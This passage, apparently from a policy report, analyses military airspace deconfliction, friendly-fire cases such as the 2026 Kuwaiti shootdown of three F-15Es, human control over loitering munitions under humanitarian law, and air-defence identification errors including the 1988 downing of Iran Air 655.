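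The third solution is a time window. The aircraft stays out of the area from 10.00 to 10.10, and the guns fire so that every shell lands between 10.02 and 10.08. Nobody needs to know exactly where the aircraft is as long as the pilot and the battery keep to the schedule. The two-minute margins allow for small timing errors, which matter because a pilot who arrives a minute early is already 14.4 kilometres ahead of plan. If the battery isn't ready by 10.08, it doesn't fire in that window.

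The first two solutions cover only the gap between updates, and there are other delays. Let v be the aircraft's speed, T the time between updates, L the time a report takes to arrive, D the time the staff take to decide and fire, and F the shell's flight time. If nobody can warn the pilot, the buffer B has to satisfy

B ≥ v × (T + L + D + F).

Updates come every 30 seconds, transmission takes 5 seconds, the decision takes 15 and the shell's flight takes 60. The total is 110 seconds, so the buffer has to be 26.4 kilometres. Cutting the update interval to zero would still leave 19.2 kilometres, so better tracking helps but can't make a 10-kilometre buffer safe when the shell takes a minute to arrive. Staff can reduce the distance by calling the pilot or by projecting the aircraft's course forward, which works until the pilot turns.

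All of this assumes that the aircraft's position reaches the people who are about to fire, which is often doubtful when several countries' forces operate together.

### Partners in one building

In the Middle East, militaries make these arrangements mainly at the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. According to the US Central Command release *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026), the centre is more than 20 years old and includes representatives of 17 nations, who coordinate the use of military aircraft across the region. Dealing with one centre is far simpler for each country than settling its flights separately with the 16 others. But a fighter pilot or radar operator at home may not know what their country's liaison officer at Al Udeid knows.

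On 12 January 2026, Central Command and its partners opened the Middle Eastern Air Defense – Combined Defense Operations Cell (MEAD-CDOC) inside the centre. It makes sense to put the people who schedule friendly flights in the same place as the people who shoot at hostile aircraft, because each group needs to know what the other is doing. The cell's announced duties are to plan multinational exercises, run drills, respond to contingencies, and share information and threat warnings.

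Kristian Alexander, of the Rabdan Security and Defence Institute in the United Arab Emirates, described a more ambitious role for the cell in Breaking Defense's *US launches air defense operations cell in Qatar with Gulf states* (2026). He said it was designed to synchronise early warning, threat tracking and engagement decisions across several countries in near real time. If it could do that, it might stop one partner from firing at another's aircraft. But sharing a warning is much easier than sharing a decision to fire, because a government may not want foreign officers to be able to hold back its own pilots. Central Command's list of duties does not include that power.

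The US Army had also opened two bilateral command posts for air and missile defence in 2025, one with Qatar and one with Bahrain. Two forces that work together every day can settle details that a meeting of 17 would not reach, such as which radio frequency to use when a track looks wrong. A bilateral post helps less when the aircraft enters a third country's airspace. Central Command's release did not mention a similar post with Kuwait.

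### A telephone line between rivals

Partners can tell each other who is flying and why, but rivals in the same airspace usually want to disclose only what they must to avoid a collision or an accidental battle. The United States and Russia had this problem over Syria, where both were bombing and they supported opposing sides. In October 2015 they signed a flight safety memorandum covering safe conduct in the air, radio frequencies for crews, and a telephone line between the two militaries on the ground. The Pentagon stressed that the two sides would not share intelligence or targets.

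Even a narrow arrangement like this can prevent accidents, and the two air forces flew near each other for years without shooting each other down. But it depends on the message being correct and on somebody taking the call. In September 2016 American-led aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. An American military inquiry found that officers had told the Russians the strikes would be about 9 kilometres south of an airfield, but the targets were 3 to 6 kilometres south of it. When a Russian officer rang to report the mistake, he waited 27 minutes for his usual contact, and 15 of the 37 strikes took place during the wait.

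A rival may also have reasons to withhold information. In February 2018 a force of pro-government fighters advanced on a post near Deir ez-Zor where American troops were stationed. American officers reached their Russian counterparts on the deconfliction line without trouble, and the Russians told them that no Russian forces were involved. American aircraft and artillery then attacked the column and killed many of the fighters, including Russian mercenaries whom the Russian officers had not mentioned.

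On this comparison, partners should do much better, because they can exchange flight plans, codes and liaison officers, and have no motive to mislead one another about which aircraft are theirs. The first days of the war on Iran tested that expectation.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait at 7.03 am local time on 2 March 2026 (1 March in Washington). CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

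Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three US F-15Es Shot Down by Kuwaiti Friendly Fire; Crews Safe* quotes a joint statement from the day before, when the cell at Al Udeid was seven weeks old, in which the United States, Kuwait and five other Arab states commended their "effective air and missile defense cooperation".

#### Who fired

"Air defences" might have meant a missile battery or an aircraft, but reporting soon pointed to an aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the episode said on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on sources familiar with the initial accounts, that a single Kuwaiti pilot fired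 three missiles. The Romanian news site Digi24 gives a fuller version of that report, in which a second American official cautioned that Kuwaiti ground defences might have played a part.

Videos of the incident fit the account of a fighter attack, though nobody has officially authenticated them. One appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. TWZ judged that the footage was probably genuine and that the missile was probably a heat-seeking Sidewinder, a short-range weapon that can strike without warning. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six people also suggested that the missiles had small warheads and were fired from behind. This is reasonable evidence that a fighter fired, but the claim that one pilot fired all three missiles rests on anonymous sources. Binnie (2026) still described that claim as uncorroborated in *Iran conflict 2026*, a report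 for the defence publisher Janes on an Iranian television interview of 17 June.

#### Which arrangement failed

A Kuwaiti pilot who knew the day's air tasking order would have expected American fighters, but it is not public whether he or his controllers had it. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) lists several other unknowns, including whether the aircraft shared positions through Link 16, a military data link, and how closely Kuwait's air defences were integrated with the coalition. The Aviationist's editor, David Cenciotti, thought a shared Link 16 network unlikely. He also said that coordination tends to be weakest in the first days of a war, citing the 2011 campaign in Libya.

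Digi24 expected investigators to ask whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned flight paths, whether the F-15Es were on the correct routes, whether the two sides could communicate by voice or data, and whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer an electronic query with a friendly code, were working. These questions correspond closely to the measures a theatre command relies on. Dan Karbler, a retired general who led the US Army's space and missile defence command, said that such incidents usually result from several communication or equipment failures together. If so, fixing any one of them might have prevented the incident.

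All of these were harder because Central Command was using 19 types of aircraft, which shared the sky with American cruise missiles and rockets, Iranian missiles and drones, and the interceptors fired at them. Mark Gunzinger, a retired bomber pilot, added that radars and jamming can interfere with military communications, and that some of the region's air defence systems are not integrated with one another.

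The direction the F-15Es were flying may also have mattered. Cenciotti assumed that they were on their way home. If he was right, they were approaching from the same side as an Iranian attack would. Airspace planners deal with this by giving returning crews a corridor with a set route, height and time, so that defenders know an aircraft inside it is probably friendly. This works only if the defending pilot knows about the corridor.

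Missing flight plans could explain why a Kuwaiti pilot went to investigate the formation, but his decision to fire is harder to explain. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine said a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and that a missing code is no reason to attack. He added that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ he could imagine a ground controller wrongly directing the Kuwaiti pilot onto the formation, and the pilot then seeing what he wanted to see, but he thought even that was close to implausible. He said a pilot might fire one missile by accident, but not three.

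One mistake could have produced all three shots if the pilot had already decided that the whole formation was Iranian. This would fit the 1994 case, in which a pair of pilots destroyed both helicopters on one false identification. TWZ considered it highly improbable that anyone would make the same identification mistake three times, which is true if each shot followed a fresh judgement. The Aviationist would not rule out a deliberate attack, but the only published evidence for one is the strangeness of the event.

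#### The drone attack and the Iranian raid

One explanation for the pilot's readiness to fire is that an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The Wall Street Journal's source said that the shootdown came soon after this attack and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge. However, KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), an ABC News article about the US Army's inquiry, puts the drone's impact at about 9.30 in the morning of 1 March, more than 21 hours before the F-15Es fell.

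The attack could still have influenced the defenders the next day. The inquiry found that no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. People who have just learned that a threat can arrive unseen may be quicker to fire at whatever they see. That would help explain the defenders' haste, though it hardly explains how someone at close range could mistake a large twin-engined fighter for an enemy.

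Iran has offered its own explanation. In the interview of 17 June, three men whom state television presented as pilots said that they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from F-5 fighters on the second day of the war, and that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. They also said that the American jets were heading towards Iran, which contradicts Cenciotti's assumption. Trevithick (2026), in *Iranian F-5s Bombing U.S. Forces In Kuwait Should Be A Wake-Up Call*, reports that in April anonymous American officials described a raid by one F-5, and that in August a retired American general, Glen VanHerck, spoke of three. Central Command would not comment.

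So there probably was a raid, but it is unclear whether it caused the shootdown. The raid was dated to the second day of the war, 1 March, and the F-15Es fell early on the third day. Iranian television also had an obvious interest in claiming three American fighters. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that Kuwaiti pilots had good reason to expect enemy jets. Central Command itself listed Iranian aircraft among the attackers, and Qatar announced on 2 March that it had shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers.

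#### What investigators have published since

Very little information about the Kuwaiti incident has been made public. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that one of the pilots who ejected over Kuwait was shot down again about a month later by an Iranian surface-to-air missile. On 12 August, Trevithick wrote that neither government had explained how the Kuwaiti incident happened. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) tallies 81 aircraft reported lost or damaged and includes reports from September, but it still lists the three jets only as destroyed by friendly fire.

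New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* draws a different lesson, about the danger of AI, and a version of its argument could turn out to be right. Software may have built the picture on a controller's screen, and if it had labelled the F-15Es hostile, the controller could have passed the error on to the pilot. But nobody has published evidence that this happened. On present reporting, a person in a cockpit fired at aircraft he could probably see, so the case should count as evidence about regional deconfliction and visual identification, not as an example of automation bias.

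It is also a single incident. By 3 March about 200 fighters had taken part in the campaign and carried out 2,000 strikes, according to Central Command's commander, and these were the first American aircraft lost. The command's defenders can fairly argue that its arrangements kept many aircraft apart under heavy attack. But the number of flights may make the record look better than it is, because most of them probably never came near an armed partner who was unsure of their identity. A useful failure rate would count only such encounters, and no government has released that figure.

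### Gaps inside one country's forces

Coordination can fail without any foreign partner, as it did in 1994 and again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Navy jet. VanHerck described a similar problem in the war on Iran, saying that two American services, apparently the Army and the Air Force, had argued over who should defend air bases and that nobody had settled the dispute. He also warned against running long-range missile defences and counter-drone weapons as separate systems that don't combine their data. One crew might then know about a friendly aircraft when another crew at the same base did not.

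The loss of an American F-16 off Oman on 4 December 2026 may be another such case. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026), published the next day, reports that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had shot it down. Iran's military command denied responsibility and also suggested American friendly fire. Other early reports gave different explanations. Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon thought an Iranian surface-to-air missile was the likely cause, and President Trump mentioned a possible fault in the aircraft.

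Central Command said only that the cause was under investigation and that the pilot was in good condition. If the initial review proves correct, investigators will have to ask why a crew fired on an aircraft from its own country's forces nine months into the war, because gaps in coordination between allies would not explain the loss.

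## What the operator must judge inside the authorised envelope

Deconfliction misses things that nobody recorded or that happened after the last check. The operator has to catch these, including attacks that are wrong even though they stay inside the authorised envelope.

### Five things to judge

Armed forces publish little about what their operators see on screen, so the last column of this table assumes a common layout with live video, a labelled box round the detected object, a map, and battery and radio link readings.

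| Judgement | Information needed | Does a typical display provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object what the system says it is? | A clear picture, a second kind of sensor, and the features behind the match | Partly. It has video and a label, but seldom the reason for the label |
| Do the facts behind the authorisation still hold? | The date and source of the intelligence, and any change since | Rarely. Headquarters has this |
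| Have civilians or friendly forces entered? | A wide, current view, and friendly positions | Partly. The view is often narrow and the positions may be old |
| Is the system behaving normally? | What normal looks like, and an independent check on position and sensors | Partly. It shows only faults that the system can detect |
| Is there time to stop it? | Time to impact, radio delay, and the last moment when an abort works | Sometimes the first, seldom the others |

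To judge identity, the operator needs to know what the software matched. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) contrasts two Israeli weapons. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile emitters. An object is a target because it emits such a signal, so a match is good evidence. A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a camera, would compare an object's appearance with learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. A civilian crane lorry with its boom folded might share some of them. A label such as "radar vehicle, 94 per cent" does not show which features produced the match, and the figure may not mean that 94 out of 100 such objects are radar vehicles.

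The facts behind an authorisation can change while the object looks the same. A civilian lorry requisitioned by an army to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it is used that way. A radar vehicle's status is more stable, but a ceasefire may have begun. The operator wouldn't see that on video, so someone at headquarters has to tell them.

Zooming in helps an operator identify a target but hides what is around it. At 3 kilometres, a camera with a 2-degree field of view covers a strip about 105 metres wide. If the radar vehicle is in the centre, a bus 60 metres to one side would be outside the frame.

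Abnormal behaviour is hard to spot if the display relies on the same faulty data as the weapon. If an enemy feeds a munition false satellite signals, its symbol will appear in the expected place on the map while the munition is somewhere else. An operator could notice the error by checking the video against known landmarks. The open field at Kunduz was a similar warning, but the crew carried on.

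Some operators have to release weapons without seeing the target. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 guest post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has a description of the target, its coordinates and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch without seeing the compound or its surroundings. The pilot can tell whether the aircraft is working properly, but has to trust other people's assessments of the target and the civilians near it.

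### An ambulance at minute 25

The loitering munition in the earlier example is authorised to attack radar vehicles inside a set area for 40 minutes. At minute 25, its software matches a radar vehicle 6 kilometres away, just as a hospital ambulance carrying two medics and a patient parks beside it. At 50 metres a second, the munition would strike 120 seconds later, at minute 27. The figures are invented, but the example shows how much depends on the operator's role.

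| Minute | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | No contact after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew launches, and the operator waits for a request | The crew launches, and the operator watches | The crew launches, and its part is over |
| 25 | The munition sends a request and flies closer without attacking | The munition turns towards the vehicle and an alert appears | The munition turns towards the vehicle |
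| 26 | The operator looks at both vehicles | The operator sees a second vehicle but can't tell what it is | The munition is 3 kilometres away |
| 27 | The operator has recognised the ambulance and refuses | The munition strikes unless the operator has stopped it | The munition strikes |
| 33 | The ambulance leaves, and the operator can approve an attack | If the operator stopped the first attack, a second is possible | Nothing further happens |
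| 40 | Any unused authority expires | Any unused authority expires | The authority has already been used |

If the operator must approve each attack, the ambulance survives if the operator recognises it. Delaying the attack does little harm as long as the radar vehicle stays where it is and the battery lasts. But the operator's judgement covers only the situation at the moment of approval. If the munition had found the vehicle a minute earlier and the operator had approved the attack at minute 24, the ambulance would have arrived halfway through the munition's approach. The operator would then have needed a way to withdraw the approval and enough time to use it.

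The operator has less than the full two minutes to use the veto, and waiting for a clearer picture shortens that time further. If the video takes 2 seconds to arrive, an abort command takes another 2, and the munition needs 10 seconds to pull out of its dive, the operator has 106 seconds. If the picture is too poor to distinguish an ambulance from a van until the munition is within 2 kilometres, only 40 seconds of flight remain. After the same delays, the operator has 26 seconds to recognise the ambulance, decide and send the command.

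A veto also depends on the radio link. According to *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021), a military drone that loses contact typically waits for a set period, flies to a chosen area, circles there and then returns or lands. A munition with similar instructions would break off its attack. If it were programmed to continue instead, an operator who lost the link at minute 26 could no longer supervise it. The exercises, which involved 198 experts from 75 countries, treated the degree of control as a separate choice for each step of a strike. A force could, for example, let software search for targets unsupervised but require a person's approval before the munition attacks.

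Without contact, only the munition's own sensors and instructions can save the ambulance. A Harpy breaks off if the radar stops transmitting before impact, but it searches for radar signals and wouldn't detect a parked ambulance. A munition with a camera could be programmed to abort whenever another vehicle was within, say, 50 metres of the target. That would protect the ambulance even if the munition couldn't recognise it as one. But the rule would also prevent many lawful attacks, and an enemy who learned of it could protect every radar by parking an old van beside it.

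### What the law requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but states generally recognise the core duties described here as customary law, which binds them without a treaty.

Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. The radar vehicle is a military objective by its nature and remains one when an ambulance parks beside it. Forces may not target the ambulance, but that rule alone doesn't determine whether they may strike the radar vehicle.

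Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two, and the operator's screen is unlikely to show the information needed to judge the advantage. If the radar is guiding missiles towards aircraft that will be in range within a minute, destroying it now may save several crews. If it is only switched on, striking at minute 27 instead of minute 33 may gain almost nothing. Some states assess the advantage from the attack as a whole, so a commander might also count the value of opening a route for an air raid.

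Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce harm to civilians as far as feasible. Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or can't be hit without excessive civilian harm. For the ambulance, these precautions may matter more than the proportionality calculation. The authorisation has 13 minutes left at impact, so an operator who could wait safely would struggle to justify not waiting.

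The duty to cancel has little effect when the crew has no picture, because no fact can then "become apparent" to them. A force might therefore seem to escape the duty by cutting the link. The wider duty to take feasible precautions weighs against that, because a force that chose not to use an available, working link would have to explain why using it wasn't feasible.

Verification doesn't require certainty. Among the national standards Sari collects, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari prefers a sliding standard that depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Under any of these standards, a fixed confidence setting in the munition's software can't account for a nearby ambulance unless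 the designers have included a rule for nearby vehicles.

Lawyers disagree about when people must make these assessments. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the system. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at minute 0 that any strike the system might make in the area during the 40 minutes would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. An ambulance is much easier to foresee on a main road near a hospital than in an empty desert.

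Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and at minute 0 the munition hasn't found one. Part of the verification therefore remains to be done after launch, as does part of the proportionality assessment, because nobody can estimate the harm around an unknown target. Sari thinks the law allows a machine to do the remaining work if it can do so well enough. When people can feasibly do it better, the duty normally requires their involvement, unless the delay would destroy the military advantage and outweigh the added protection.

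Sari is right that a general forecast at minute 0 cannot replace checking the actual location. But leaving that check to a machine would protect the medics only if it could detect them and respond correctly. Sari himself reports that nearly everyone agrees that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI lacks the judgement for it.

### Where the judgement belongs

US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while campaign groups and some lawyers ask for "meaningful human control". Neither phrase specifies whether someone has to be watching at minute 25. According to Sari, a United Nations draft of June 2026 called for both human judgement and control, without constant direct control, and for a human to ensure the "assessment of legal obligations". The last requirement could mean that a person must make every legal assessment,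 or only be accountable for it. Several delegations complained that the idea was too vague.

The delegates have time to settle this. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states instead agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

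#### Before launch

Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that appropriate judgement means an informed human decision before the use of force, by people who remain accountable for it. He describes a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target where jamming prevents radio contact. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it afterwards. In his view, the human role is the same as with today's radar-guided missiles. The US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones.

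This is a serious argument. Gunners can't recall a shell in flight if an ambulance reaches the target, and few people conclude that artillery is therefore unlawful. But a shell flies for only about a minute, and the gunners know where it will land. The munition's crew made its decision 25 minutes earlier without knowing where the munition would hit.

Horowitz's own examples also suggest more caution on the ground. He argues that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission. A munition hunting vehicles along a public road is more like the tank than the missile, because it may encounter ambulances, which are absent from an air battle. His reasoning therefore doesn't require accepting the no-contact arrangement for such a munition.

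In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He admits that current US policy gives commanders little guidance on those decisions. To fill this gap, he proposes training and certification for the people involved, clear authority to launch, restrictions suited to each mission, and accountability when something goes wrong.

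His proposals could help protect the ambulance before launch. A checklist might make staff ask about hospitals and traffic, and they could then choose another area or reduce the 40 minutes to 10. If the munition struck the ambulance anyway, his system for reporting and investigating mistakes might prevent a similar strike later. But none of this would stop a munition already in the air, unless the mission's restrictions included a working link or a rule for aborting.

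In the ICRC post, Ekelhof uses the F-16 example to argue that control is spread across the analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots who contribute to a strike, so it would be a mistake to judge human control only by what the pilot can see. Ekelhof doesn't argue that planning is always enough, and accepts that different situations may need different forms of control.

In the ambulance case, this approach widens the search for someone who could have prevented the strike. Another drone crew may have seen the ambulance, or the hospital may have reported its journey to a liaison office. But their knowledge would help only if it reached somebody who could stop the munition. The comparison with the F-16 is also limited, because in that case staff had examined one compound and estimated the harm around it, while nobody had done that for the place where the munition found its radar vehicle.

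#### Close to the attack

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 makes the clearest demand for judgement at the time of the attack. In a 2016 paper that Sari quotes, he argued that people must apply legal judgement to an attack "on that specific military objective at that time". Some senior officers have held a similar view, including Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who wrote that the law of war creates an expectation that the person at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment. On this view, somebody has to look at both vehicles before the munition strikes.

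The ICRC expects commanders to assess every possible strike before activation. It also wants new rules that would require effective supervision and timely deactivation, limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and ban their use where civilians are present. Under those rules, the crew could still attack radar vehicles, but not on a road that civilians use, and someone would have to watch in case an ambulance arrived.

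In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, supports meaningful human control but doesn't confine it to the last moments either. He wants people to establish it at different stages of developing and using AI. He criticises talk of a human "in the loop" for ignoring the people involved earlier and for setting no standard for the quality of their involvement. Without such a standard, a person who pressed "approve" at minute 25 without looking at the picture would count as in the loop but do nothing to protect the ambulance. His view is closer to Ekelhof's than their different vocabulary suggests.

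Requiring judgement close to the attack has drawbacks. Horowitz points out that US forces are preparing for a war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If every attack needed a link, jamming could make a munition useless, and a commander might have to send a crewed aircraft into danger instead. People close to an attack can also misjudge it. The gunship crew at Kunduz was circling the hospital it attacked, and the Kuwaiti pilot could probably see the American fighters.

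#### What a late look is worth

A calculation shows why planning and late supervision both matter. Suppose that a civilian vehicle stops beside any given spot on the road about once every 10 hours and stays for 10 minutes on average. Let a be the rate of arrival and d the rate of departure, both per hour. If the spot was empty t hours before impact, the chance that a vehicle is there at impact is

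a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)t)).

The table compares this road with a quieter one.

| How often a vehicle stops | Last look 27 minutes before impact | Last look 2 minutes before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 hours | 1.5 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Every 100 hours | 0.16 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

Without any look, the risk on the busier road would be 1.6 per cent, so the picture taken at launch is nearly useless by minute 27. A late look cuts the risk to about a fifth. Choosing the quieter road cuts it to about a tenth, which supports careful planning, and doing both cuts it to about a fiftieth.

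The formula assumes that vehicles arrive at random, but ambulances go where people are hurt, so they may be more common near a battle. It also assumes that the operator recognises every vehicle in view and stops the attack. If the operator missed half of them, the risk on the busier road would be about 0.9 per cent instead of 0.3.

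## Air defence crews and the shortest decisions

Air defence crews have worked under time pressure alongside automated systems for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 militaries have air defence systems. They studied 28 of these systems and concluded that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Official inquiries into the worst mistakes make it possible to compare what the equipment showed with what the crew thought was happening.

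### How a track becomes hostile

A computer joins successive radar echoes into a track with a number, position, course, speed and usually a height. The track doesn't show what kind of aircraft produced the echoes, so the crew has to work that out from several clues, each of which has innocent explanations.

| Clue | What looks hostile | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | None, or a code the enemy uses | A broken transponder, or a reply from another aircraft |
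| Speed | Fast or increasing | A friendly fighter on its way home |
| Height | Low or falling | An airliner taking off or landing |
| Flight path | Straight towards the ship or battery | An air route that passes overhead |
| Origin | A military airfield | An airport that airlines share with the air force |
| Radio | No answer to warnings | A crew listening to another frequency |

An aircraft's transponder can answer an IFF query in several modes. Modes 1 and 2 carry military codes. Mode 3 carries a four-digit code that both airliners and military aircraft use, so it is weak evidence of an airliner. Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friendly aircraft.

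The crew then identifies the track as, for example, friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. Rules of engagement determine whether the crew may fire. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Crews can normally also fire in self-defence when an aircraft attacks or shows hostile intent, so a crew under a strict order may still shoot at something that seems to be coming straight for it.

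### What a missing reply proves

An enemy seldom sends a valid friendly reply, but friends sometimes fail to send one as well. Let h be the number of hostile aircraft approaching, f the number of friendly and civilian ones, and m the share of those whose reply never reaches the crew. If hostile aircraft never reply, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is

h/(h + f × m).

Suppose that 10 aircraft in 1,000 are hostile and that 2 per cent of the other 990 fail to reply to a query. The crew then sees about 20 silent friendly aircraft and 10 silent hostile ones, so a silent aircraft has about a one in three chance of being hostile. If faults raise the failure rate to 20 per cent, that chance drops to about 5 per cent. If the crew's own equipment has stopped receiving replies, every aircraft appears silent and the chance is 1 per cent, the same as before the query.

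During a heavy raid, the same silence is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If 100 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile and the failure rate is 2 per cent, 85 per cent of the silent ones are enemies. Crews under attack therefore have some reason to treat silence as a threat, if they know their equipment works. Even then it is not proof, as the former pilot who commented on the Kuwait losses pointed out.

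### Manual and automatic firing

In manual operation, a person chooses the track and orders each shot. In semi-automatic operation, software ranks the threats, assigns a launcher and calculates when to fire, but a person has to approve. In automatic operation, the crew sets criteria beforehand, and the system fires at any track that meets them unless somebody stops it. In this mode, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The names and details of these modes differ between systems, and a crew can run different weapons in different modes at the same time.

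Automatic modes exist because some missiles leave too little time for approval. With heights in metres, a radar can see a low-flying missile at a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

A missile flying 10 metres above the sea comes over the horizon of a radar at 16 metres when it is about 29.5 kilometres away. If the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 8 kilometres away, and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there, a missile flying at 280 metres a second leaves the crew 67 seconds to detect it, identify it and fire. One flying at 700 metres a second leaves 21 seconds.

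Crews usually see an aircraft at a normal height much earlier, so they have more time to judge it. They lose that time if they or the software mistake the aircraft for a missile, because it then falls under rules designed for much faster decisions. This happened in 2003 and again in 2024. In 1988 the crew recognised that the target was an aircraft but got the type wrong.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

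On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by two officers senior to him, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. The U.S. was investigating its own ship, and the report placed part of the blame on Iran. Crowe acknowledged four years later that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. But Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories second by second against the ship's data tapes.

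The times below are Greenwich time.

| Time | The airliner in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 87 km away, just after take-off | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | 63 km, 6,160 feet | Another operator reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 6.51 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | The ship reported an approaching F-14 to headquarters, while one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
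| 6.52 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | The captain let his planned firing point pass |
| 6.53 | 30 km, 11,230 feet | Operators reported that it was descending, and the captain decided to fire |
| 6.54 | 19 km, 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for just under four of those minutes, and Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final choice.

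#### The wrong code and the wrong height

The F-14 label came from a misattributed IFF reply. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. An operator selected its track and used a separate device to read the reply. The device kept picking up replies from the spot where he had first pointed it, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. According to Fogarty, a military aircraft on the ground had answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator read a Mode 2 code, 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. For the airliner, the ship's main system recorded only the Mode 3 code 6760, which the control tower had assigned.

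The report of a descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who insisted on it most had a console that would have shown the height rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a man who was sure he was watching an attack unconsciously misread the data to fit his belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out the distance, which was falling, and that listeners took it for the height. Several operators later remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

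The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the height on the console in front of him, but he trusted the people who made the report and passed it on. The large screens the captain used couldn't display height.

#### Did the system identify an airliner?

The inquiry does not support the claim, made in some papers, that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. Aegis held accurate data that fitted an airliner, including the civilian code, a steady climb and an ordinary speed. But Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and the radar operators couldn't judge the contact's size. People entered the track's labels, which were "unknown, assumed enemy" and later "F-14".

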